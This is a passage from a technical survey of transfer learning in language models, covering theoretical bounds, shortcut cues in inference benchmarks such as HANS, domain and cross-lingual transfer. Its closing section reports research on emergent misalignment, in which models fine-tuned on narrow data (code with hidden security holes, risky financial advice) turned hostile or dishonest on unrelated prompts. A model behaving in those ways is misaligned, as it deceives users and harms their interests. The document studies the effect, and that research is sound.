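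His mid-1990s conference paper, *Learning Model Bias*, shows that learning n tasks together takes on the order of a + b/n examples per task, where a is roughly the number needed to learn a task once the right space is known and b is the number needed to find the space. In the linear problem, a rough count of unknowns gives a = 10, for the weights on the ten features, and b = 10,000, for the 1,000 input weights that define each feature. With ten tasks, each needs about 1,010 examples, which is no better than learning its 1,000 weights separately. With 100 tasks, each needs about 110 examples, and with 1,000 tasks about 20.

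The source tasks must also differ from each other. If a thousand of them all depend on the same three features, their examples contain no information about the other seven, and pre-training doesn't help a downstream task that needs those. Later theorists made this condition explicit. Tahir and colleagues credit Tripuraneni and colleagues (2020) with a general bound on transfer error that depends on how diverse the source tasks' features are.

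A bound from 2025 extends the sharing argument to networks with far more weights than examples. Gan and colleagues attribute it to Zakerinia and colleagues. It limits the gap between test error and training error, averaged over n tasks with m examples each, to

√[ (ℓ(E) + ℓ_E(f₁, …, f_n)) ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ] / √(2mn)

Here ℓ(E) is the number of bits needed to write down what the tasks share, ℓ_E is the number needed for everything specific to each task, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Suppose the shared part takes 10,000 bits and each task adds 100. For 100 tasks with 1,000 examples each, the gap is at most about 0.26. For one task, the limit is about 1.9, which is too large to be informative. As with intrinsic dimension, the bound does not include the number of weights in the network. Unlike Baxter's main theorem, it covers only the tasks in the training set.

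Ruder suggested in 2018 that predicting each word might count as a separate task. Under this view, a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives 30,000 varied tasks of the form "is this the next token?" But Baxter's theorem requires the new task to come from the same environment as the old ones. Judging whether a review is positive is not one of the 30,000 tasks, so a theory of language models has to explain how it is related to next-token prediction.

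### Reading a label from the next word

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, assume a connection between next-word prediction and classification. For example, if a film review is followed by "This movie is", the true probabilities of the next word reveal the sentiment, since "good" is likelier after a positive review and "boring" after a negative one. They call a classification task natural if a weighted sum of next-word probabilities solves it. In this definition, B is the largest weight that any word may have, and τ is the loss that remains with the best weights.

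B is large when the words that distinguish the classes are rare. Suppose the probabilities of "good" and "boring" differ by only 0.02. A common classification loss reaches zero when the score is at least 1 in the right direction, so the two words need weights of +50 and −50. If a better prompt makes the total probabilities of positive and negative adjectives differ by 0.2, weights of +5 and −5 are enough.

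Their main theorem bounds the classification loss that a linear classifier can reach using a language model's predicted probabilities:

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

Here ε is how far the model's language-modelling loss is above the lowest possible loss, and γ is roughly the share of the pre-training text that resembles the downstream task. The proof has three steps. A small language-modelling error means that the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones on average, so a weighted sum of them is close too, provided the weights are bounded. In the worst case, all of the error falls on film reviews, which is why γ appears. A small change in the sum can change the classification loss only slightly.

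The theorem improves on the GPT-2 paper's argument, which held only for a model at the optimum. It also gives a reason why better language models, more relevant text and good prompts all help. But the guarantee is very weak. With B = 5 and film reviews making up a thousandth of the text, ε would have to be 0.0000002 to keep the second term at 0.1. Nobody can measure ε, because the lowest possible loss on English is unknown, but no real model is likely to be that close to it. Saunshi and colleagues prove a tighter version in which γ can be close to 1 if the model's errors are spread randomly over the text, but ε would still have to be about 0.0002.

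The theorem also doesn't give the number of labels needed to find the weights, which the linear example was meant to show, and it doesn't cover fine-tuning.

The assumption holds up fairly well. Saunshi and colleagues tested it with frozen features from the smallest GPT-2 on two tasks, classifying sentiment (a two-class version of SST-2's source data) and news topics (AG News). They trained linear classifiers on the model's 768 features, on the average of its word vectors weighted by predicted probability, and on the probabilities of a few relevant words. The random mixtures are 768 arbitrary combinations of all the probabilities.

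| Accuracy (%) | Sentiment | Sentiment, with prompt | News topic | News topic, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two words per class | 78.7 | 79.1 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| At most 30 words | 82.6 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Average predicted word vector | 83.3 | 87.3 | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Random mixtures of all words | 67.5 | 76.4 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
| The model's own features | 87.5 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
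| Fine-tuning | 91.4 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 94.4 |

Classifiers that use only thirty next-word probabilities score within four to seven points of those that use the full set of features. OpenAI's earlier experiment with GPT and the word "very" had provided similar evidence.

The last few points are harder to explain. For a model that computes its predictions from 768 features, the theorem applies to the average predicted word vector, not to the features. Saunshi and colleagues show that the vector and the features would be interchangeable if one were a linear function of the other, but in GPT-2 a linear function left between 18% and 39% of the variation unexplained. The features always did better than the vector, and they don't know why.

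The theory implies that transfer fails when the next word reveals little about the label. Sentiment and topic are favourable cases. The next word probably reveals much less about a label that depends on a coding manual, such as "Unknown" for attacks in Meher's terrorism data.

### Text from hidden states

Wei, Xie and Ma (2021), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, try to prove what Saunshi and colleagues assume. They model text as the output of a hidden Markov model. At each position, the text is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. The state determines the probability of each word, and the next state depends only on the current one. The downstream label depends on how likely each hidden state is at the start of the text. They also assume a masked language model that predicts every masked word with exactly the right probabilities.

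In an example with two hidden states, sport and business, and a three-word vocabulary, the words "match", "market" and "the" have probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 in the sport state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the business state. If the model predicts probabilities of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.6 for a masked word, the probability p that the state is sport must satisfy 0.3p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.25, so p is 0.75. The probability of each hidden state can be recovered from the model's predictions by a linear calculation. By the first theorem, a linear head can therefore reproduce the correct label for every text.

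That works only if no state's word probabilities are a mixture of the others'. If a third state, sports business, has probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the same prediction fits either a 75% chance of sport and 25% of business, or a 50% chance each of sport and sports business. The word probabilities don't determine which is right, so transfer can fail.

The condition requires the vocabulary to have at least as many words as there are hidden states. Wei and colleagues say this is unrealistic, since hidden Markov models describe language better when they have more states than words. Their second theorem relaxes the condition by adding prompt tuning, which trains an artificial token at the start of the input along with the head. The token can steer the model away from states irrelevant to the task, so only the relevant states need distinguishable words. In a further version, the text also has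 a long-term memory that rarely changes, and a head with attention can recover the label under weaker conditions.

Even so, these assumptions are further from real text than those of Saunshi and colleagues. Language is not a hidden Markov model, no masked model is perfect, and the theorems leave out ordinary fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues ran experiments only on artificial text generated by hidden Markov models and did not test a real language model. In their experiments, prompt tuning did well when the strict condition failed, and training the head alone did badly, as the theory predicts.

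### When the learned features get in the way

Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 returns to networks that learn their own features, and is mostly about when pre-training does harm. In *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) study networks with infinitely wide layers, because averages over infinitely many units follow exact equations. They can also vary how strongly pre-training changes the hidden layers.

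Tahir and colleagues' network kept only the direction it needed for the source task. With a milder setting, the infinitely wide linear network strengthens that direction and keeps all the others. If the source data are unlimited, Lauditi and colleagues prove that frozen features then always beat training from scratch, unless the two tasks are completely unrelated. The error is

(1 − ν) × [1 − 2χα²ν/(1 + χν) + χ²α²ν²/(1 + χν)²]

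where ν is the number of target examples divided by the number of inputs (less than 1), α is the similarity of the two tasks, and χ is how much pre-training strengthened the source direction. Take two fairly similar tasks, with α = 0.8, and a moderate χ of 2.

| Target examples per 1,000 inputs | From scratch | Source direction strengthened | Only the source direction left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
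| 800 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Pre-training that discards everything but the source direction leaves a permanent error of 1 − α² = 0.36. In Tahir and colleagues' theory, then, the harm comes from pre-training that specialises completely, and a network that keeps some unused features avoids it.

Pre-training can also fail when source data are limited, because the network strengthens accidental patterns in its sample along with the real ones. Frozen features can then do worse than training from scratch, particularly when target examples are plentiful. Lauditi and colleagues work out the general form of this error but don't solve for all of its constants.

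In simulations with nonlinear two-layer networks, pre-training on a linear function helped the network learn a quadratic one. Pre-training on a fifth-degree polynomial did not help with a second-degree one. The paper suggests that transfer from hard tasks to easy ones fails because the network relies on complicated features that the easy task doesn't need. This can't be a general rule for language, since predicting the next word is surely harder than sorting film reviews and still helps with it. Perhaps models learn easy patterns along with hard ones from ordinary text. The paper's only real data were small photographs, where pre-training on two kinds of object helped with two others when only 200 target images were available.

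Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study which solution fine-tuning reaches when a network has more weights than examples and many solutions fit the labels perfectly. In their model, each input has its own coefficient, the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight. They prove that fine-tuning reaches the solution that minimizes a penalty that depends on the pre-trained coefficients and the size of the starting weights.

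To illustrate the difference, suppose pre-training gave a model's two inputs coefficients of 2 and 0.1, and the only fine-tuning example requires β₁ + 1.2β₂ = 1.

| What fine-tuning minimises | Solution (β₁, β₂) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| β₁²/2 + β₂²/0.1 | (0.93, 0.06) | Reuses the input that pre-training relied on |
| \|β₁\| + \|β₂\| | (0, 0.83) | Ignores pre-training and uses as few inputs as possible |
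| β₁² + β₂² | (0.41, 0.49) | Ignores pre-training and spreads the answer over the inputs |

Anguita and colleagues prove that no choice of starting weights gives both full reuse and the strongest preference for few inputs. An intermediate setting gives some of each and works best when the downstream task needs only some of the pre-trained features. Full reuse is best when the task needs the same features as pre-training, but reuse hurts when the task needs entirely new ones. Transfer also fails if the starting weights are too large, because fine-tuning is then in the case described in the last row of the table, where pre-training has no effect. Their formula for the resulting error agreed with simulations, but it relies on a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous.

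They tested these ideas on an image network that they pre-trained on 98 classes of small photographs and fine-tuned on two more. Making the early layers smaller at the start of pre-training improved the fine-tuned results, although the different sizes did not always rank in the same order. They also tried small Transformers, but on modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, rather than on language. All these experiments measure error on data like the fine-tuning examples, so they would not reveal the damage Kumar and colleagues found on unfamiliar data when fine-tuning distorts good features.

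Someone who downloads a base model cannot change how its early layers were initialized, but they can choose the initial scale of the new task head. In this theory, a large initial scale is one of the things that makes fine-tuning lose the benefit of pre-training. On the image network, reducing the head's scale before fine-tuning helped at intermediate numbers of examples.

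## Tests on unfamiliar data, domains and languages

Raji and colleagues objected that a few benchmark tasks can't represent language as a whole. A narrower worry is that a model with a high score may not have learned even the benchmark's own task. The same crowd workers usually write the training and test examples from the same instructions, so a model that picks up their writing habits will do well on both. To check for this, researchers remove part of the input, write examples on which a likely shortcut fails, or test the model on text from another source or language.

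### Guessing the label from one sentence

SNLI's crowd workers wrote a true, a possibly true and a false hypothesis for each photo caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on both the caption and the hypothesis, but the classifier labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MNLI it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

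The cues came from the ways workers saved effort. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the sentence that had to follow from the caption, the worker wrote that there were "at least three people" there. For the sentence that might be true, the worker added that she was providing for her family, and for the false one, the worker added "not". Vague words therefore suggest entailment, stated purposes suggest a neutral label, and negations suggest contradiction. The instructions probably contributed, because their sample answer changed two dogs running through a field to "animals outdoors", and both words became strong signs of entailment. Length is also a cue, since about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral.

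Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into easy ones, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, and ran three leading systems of the time on both. The best system scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. The gap shows that the overall score overstated how well the system judged inference. It doesn't prove that the system used the cues on every easy pair, and 72.7% is still far above guessing.

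A pre-trained encoder finds the same cues. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), ELECTRA-small reached 61.6% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% from both sentences. The paper proposes 61.6% as the SNLI baseline instead of 33.3%, which seems sensible.

Removing the cues afterwards is difficult. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word occurs only in the other two classes and becomes a cue for those. Replacing the crowd workers with a language model doesn't help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on pairs GPT-4 wrote.

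### HANS and the word-overlap rule

Cues can also lie in the relation between the two sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI were answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurred in the premise. To test this, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. One pair has the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors". A model following this rule would answer "entailment" because all the words match, but the hypothesis reverses who visited whom and doesn't follow.

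In every HANS pair, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the pairs, so a model that always treats this overlap as entailment scores 50%. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, where it reached 84% accuracy, and then tested it on HANS. The table gives its accuracy on several kinds of HANS pair, with an example of each.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? | BERT's accuracy |
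|---|---|---|---|
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | Yes | 100% |
| The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | No | 0% |
| The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | No | 6% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | No | 25% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | No | 50% |

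BERT did badly on almost every kind of pair where the rule fails, though three older systems without pre-training mostly did worse. People don't make the same mistakes, even though the sentences are odd. On a sample of HANS, linguists scored 97% and crowd workers 76%, and the crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise.

MNLI has few examples that would train a model out of the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. Among training pairs where all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 that fit the rule and 261 that contradict it. Of the 261, 133 have a negation in the premise only, so a model could handle them with a second crude rule. The model probably had the grammatical information it needed, since Merchant and colleagues found that information about subjects and objects survives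 fine-tuning on MNLI, but MNLI's labels don't require a model to use it.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether better training data would help by adding 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to MNLI and fine-tuning BERT again. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score barely changed (84.4% against 84.1%). To see whether it had only memorised the templates, they repeated the experiment with some templates left out. BERT handled some of the missing templates, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on passives whose hypothesis follows from the premise, such as the one about the authors and tourists. The added data still contained passives whose hypothesis doesn't follow, so BERT had probably learned a new crude rule in place of the old one.

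*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports that models such as BERT resist shortcuts because they generalise from the few training examples in which the shortcut fails. When there were too few of these examples, pre-trained models did as poorly as models trained from scratch. Training on suitable additional tasks at the same time improved results on difficult examples without lowering scores on ordinary ones.

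BERT's weakness on HANS is easy to reproduce and hard to remove by training on MNLI alone. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that fine-tuned BERT-base averaged 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the word-overlap pairs that mislead it. The paper's method, which searches for shortcuts and trains the model against them, raised the HANS average to 63.8% and the average on the misleading pairs to 54.3%, though the three runs behind the 54.3% differed by many points.

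### An argument test with balanced cue words

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a task that seemed to need reasoning and knowledge of the world. Each item gives a claim, a reason, and two possible assumptions, and the system has to choose the assumption under which the reason supports the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

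BERT-large reached 77% in the best of 20 runs, and its median was 71%. People without training averaged 80%. Niven and Kao were surprised that BERT came so close, since it had only 1,210 training examples and had not been given background knowledge, such as what a search engine is. They found that the word "not" occurs in exactly one of the two assumptions in 64% of the items, and that this assumption is right in 61% of those items. Other common words gave similar hints. When they fine-tuned BERT on the assumptions alone, without any claim or reason, its best run reached 71%.

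Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which makes the other assumption the right one. For example, if the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the reason supports it only if all other search engines redirect to Google. Each assumption is now right in one version of the item and wrong in the other, so its wording alone can't show whether it is right. BERT, still fine-tuned on the original items, averaged 50% on the balanced set, the score expected from guessing, and its best run reached 53%.

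Niven and Kao's conclusion that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension" is fair for a BERT fine-tuned on these 1,210 items. They also try to account for the full 77% by adding the gains from including the reason (four points) and the claim (two points) to the 71%, but this is less convincing because the figures come from the best of 20 runs and such gains need not add up. The balanced test is much better evidence. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 46 argument tasks for current models, nevertheless takes this task from the original 2018 data set, so a high score on it would be hard to interpret.

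### Larger and later models

These are largely failures of BERT, and stronger models generally do better. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) gave GPT-4o the HANS and MNLI pairs with an instruction but no examples. It scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI, while BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 52% and 84%. The researchers also cite an earlier result of 75% on HANS for ChatGPT-3.5. GPT-4o's HANS score is higher than the crowd workers' 76% and well below the linguists' 97%, though the people answered only a sample of the pairs.

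Size may not be the whole explanation. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a finding that GPT-3 and RoBERTa scored about the same on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI, although GPT-3 is hundreds of times larger. GPT-4o, by contrast, was prompted. Fine-tuning on MNLI teaches a model patterns specific to that dataset as well as the task, and a prompted model may avoid some of those patterns.

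ANLI is a harder test. In three rounds, against increasingly strong models, annotators tried to write hypotheses that the model would label wrongly, and other people checked the ones that succeeded. According to *Adversarial NLI* (2019), RoBERTa trained on ANLI scored about 43% on each of the last two rounds, hardly more than a version given only the hypotheses. In Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues' *Lost in Inference* (2024), base models up to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 stayed below 70% on the third round, even with examples in the prompt.

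Some answers still marked wrong on the older tests are not really errors. When Madaan and colleagues checked 40 MNLI pairs that the largest Llama had labelled wrongly, all were open to some interpretation. They also used a set of harder-than-average MNLI pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The majority label differed from the official one on 32% of these pairs. Scoring the largest Llama against the majority label raised its accuracy on the set from 64.0% to 69.7%.

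The most informative recent test is Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026). They removed all the nouns from inference pairs and measured how much of a model's skill remained. For three labels, where guessing scores 33.3%, the share that a model keeps is

R = 100 × (accuracy after removal − 33.3) / (accuracy before − 33.3)

R is the share of its above-chance accuracy that a model keeps when the sentence pairs are damaged. With three possible labels, a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps about 65%. People find many of the damaged pairs impossible to label, so a high R suggests that a data set contains cues that give away the answer. The systems that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% on MNLI and between 14% and 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference, as the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 kept 68% and 70% on MNLI.

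One possible explanation is that the models had seen MNLI during pre-training and memorized it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this using OLMo's pre-training text and found no link between exposure and R. They then made 316 new pairs for the main comparison, most with premises from Wikipedia articles created after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, 168 under MNLI's instructions and 148 under instructions that ruled out the known cues. Human volunteers checked the labels. The table gives the results for four of the eight models.

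| | Qwen3.8-27B | OLMo 3 7B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, MNLI style | 100.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy, no known cues | 97.3% | 94.6% | 94.6% | 96.6% |
| R without nouns, MNLI style | 72 | 73 | 60 | 53 |
| R without nouns, no known cues | 47 | 54 | 51 | 49 |
| R with only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | 49 | 59 | 56 | 46 |
| R with only nouns and verbs, no known cues | 71 | 74 | 69 | 70 |

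All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the intact sentence pairs without known cues, so they can judge inference when no shortcut is available. They also use cues when they are present. When nouns were removed, every model kept more of its skill on the MNLI-style pairs than on the pairs without known cues. When only nouns and verbs were left, which removes words such as "not" and "never", the reverse was true. A high MNLI score therefore doesn't show whether a model infers or guesses well.

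The new pairs were easier than MNLI, most had only one human check, and the hypotheses without cues were also longer. But every model tested showed the same pattern, including Grok 4.7, the only one that reasoned before answering, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Grok 4.7 averaged 77.9% over the three rounds of ANLI, compared with 56.1% for RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on ANLI and other inference data, although Grok's figure comes from a smaller sample.

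### Text from a different source

Distribution shift is a more ordinary problem than the deliberately misleading examples used in the tests so far. It occurs when a model is used on data unlike its training data, such as when a developer trains a sentiment classifier on film reviews and uses it on product reviews. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested models on realistic shifts of this kind, using seven data sets. Pre-trained Transformers such as BERT lost substantially less accuracy than LSTMs, convolutional networks and classifiers that only count words. They were also better at detecting inputs unlike their training data, a task on which many of the older models did worse than chance.

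Larger pre-trained models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, could make robustness worse, and more varied pre-training text could improve it. This supports Ruder's preference for broad source data. It is also a reason to pre-train on a large collection even where Krishna and colleagues found that pre-training on a task's own text worked as well on the usual test set.

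The advantage doesn't extend to every kind of difficulty. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models on partly noisy data and found the pre-trained Transformers less robust than the older models. The two results are compatible, because a model can perform well on a new kind of clean text and badly on text with errors. Any description of a model as robust therefore needs to include the kind of change it is robust to.

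### How fine-tuning can damage good features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar and colleagues compared fine-tuning all the weights with training only the head on frozen features. Fine-tuning usually does better on data like the labelled examples, but it can do worse when the test data are very different and the pre-trained features are good.

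A tiny model shows how this happens. It computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, from two inputs and multiplies it by a head weight v. Suppose pre-training has set b₁ = b₂ = 1 and the right answer for the downstream task is 2(x₁ + x₂). The feature needs no change, so the model only has to learn v = 2. But x₂ happens to be zero in all the labelled examples.

Training only the head gives v = 2, which is right for every input. If training instead adjusts all three weights, with v starting at zero, it changes both v and b₁ until v × b₁ = 2, which is all that fitting the labelled examples requires. With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays constant, so training ends at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The weight b₂ never changes, because x₂ is zero in every labelled example.

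| | v | b₁ | b₂ | Answer for x = (1, 0) | Answer for x = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | | | | 2 | 2 |
| Head only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All weights together | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Head first, then all weights | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both methods fit the labelled examples perfectly, so the damage shows up only on an input of the unfamiliar kind. It happens because the head starts untrained. While v is still wrong, training also changes the feature to compensate, but only the part of it that the labelled examples use. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that if the pre-trained features are good, fine-tuning does worse than training the head alone in the directions that the training data don't cover.

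Their remedy is to train the head first, with the rest of the network frozen, and then fine-tune everything. By the second step the head is nearly right, so the errors are small and the features hardly need to change. In the toy model the features don't change at all. In a real network they still adapt somewhat to the task, and Kumar and colleagues report that the two-step method did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Their experiments used images, so the size of the benefit for text is less certain.

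The method resembles a short version of ULMFiT's gradual unfreezing, which also trains the last layer first. Howard and Ruder's ablations showed little benefit from gradual unfreezing, but they measured error only on held-out examples from the same data sets. The toy model would have zero error on such examples whether or not its last layer was trained first, so their comparison could have missed a benefit on unfamiliar data.

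### Text from a specialist field

When developers know what kind of text a model will process, they can pre-train it further on that kind of text before fine-tuning. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested this on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and reviews, with two classification tasks in each field. They compared further pre-training on a large collection of text from the field with further pre-training on the task's own text without its labels, as in ULMFiT's second stage. Pre-training on the field's text improved results whether labels were plentiful or scarce, and then pre-training on the task's own text improved them further. When a large collection from the field wasn't available, they could get some of the benefit by adding automatically selected text to the task's own.

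A model pre-trained on broad text can still improve with further training on text from a particular field, even if the task has plenty of labels. The general model is a good starting point for many fields but not the best available model for any of them.

A more radical choice is to train only on specialised text. Microsoft's PubMedBERT (2020) started from random weights and used only biomedical abstracts, with a vocabulary built from them. On most biomedical tasks, it did better than models that started from general BERT and continued training on biomedical text. A specialised vocabulary probably helps because a general one breaks medical terms into many fragments. Training from scratch works only for fields with a great deal of text, such as biomedicine, which has millions of abstracts. ConfliBERT outperformed ModernBERT, a much newer general encoder, on Meher's terrorism data, which suggests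 that specialised pre-training can still be worthwhile.

### From one language to another

Transfer between languages is a harder test because the words change. Google's multilingual BERT is the same size as BERT-base and was pre-trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, without data matching sentences to their translations. Developers can fine-tune it on labelled text in one language and use it on another for which they have no labels. In 2019, researchers at Google fine-tuned it to tag parts of speech in Urdu and found that it tagged Hindi with 91% accuracy, although the two languages use different scripts. Transfer was much weaker between English and Japanese, which order their words differently.

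The Hindi result is strong evidence that some of what the model learned is shared between languages and doesn't depend on spelling. But Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar, so this result is close to the best case for transfer. Developers who need a classifier for a language with few labels often have labels only in English, and their target language may be as different from English as Japanese is.

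Coverage has grown since then, but most languages are still left out. Even mmBERT, which covers unusually many languages for an encoder, omits well over half of those Ruder counted. A model may also work poorly on a language it includes, since a language with little text on the web contributes little to pre-training. Prospects are better for languages with a moderate amount of text. Developers can cheaply extend a multilingual model to Icelandic, for example, and prompted models often do well in the South Slavic languages without labeled data.

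It is harder to tell whether models rely on shortcuts as much in other languages as in English, because SNLI, MNLI, HANS and ANLI are all in English, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested only English sentence pairs.

### When narrow training changes a model broadly

Besides sometimes failing to transfer a skill that developers want, fine-tuning can cause unwanted behaviour on unrelated tasks. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about a fifth of the time, which the original model did not. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the model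 seems to have generalised from the deception in the examples rather than from the code.

The effect also occurs outside code and OpenAI's models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then found a direction associated with honesty in the original model's internal vectors and shifted the fine-tuned model's vectors in that direction. The honesty score rose to 79.4% with one version of the method, and misaligned answers fell to 24.2%. The fine-tuned model evidently still represented honesty in much the same way. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it, though the repair was only partial.

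Emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, as some questions bring out far more bad answers than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors a model computed for a question before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's vectors in similar directions for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions. Much of the effect of narrow fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on how pre-training and instruction tuning had already arranged the model's representations. The same arrangement also lets a few thousand labels teach a useful task, so developers can't assume that a small, specialised data set will have only a limited effect.
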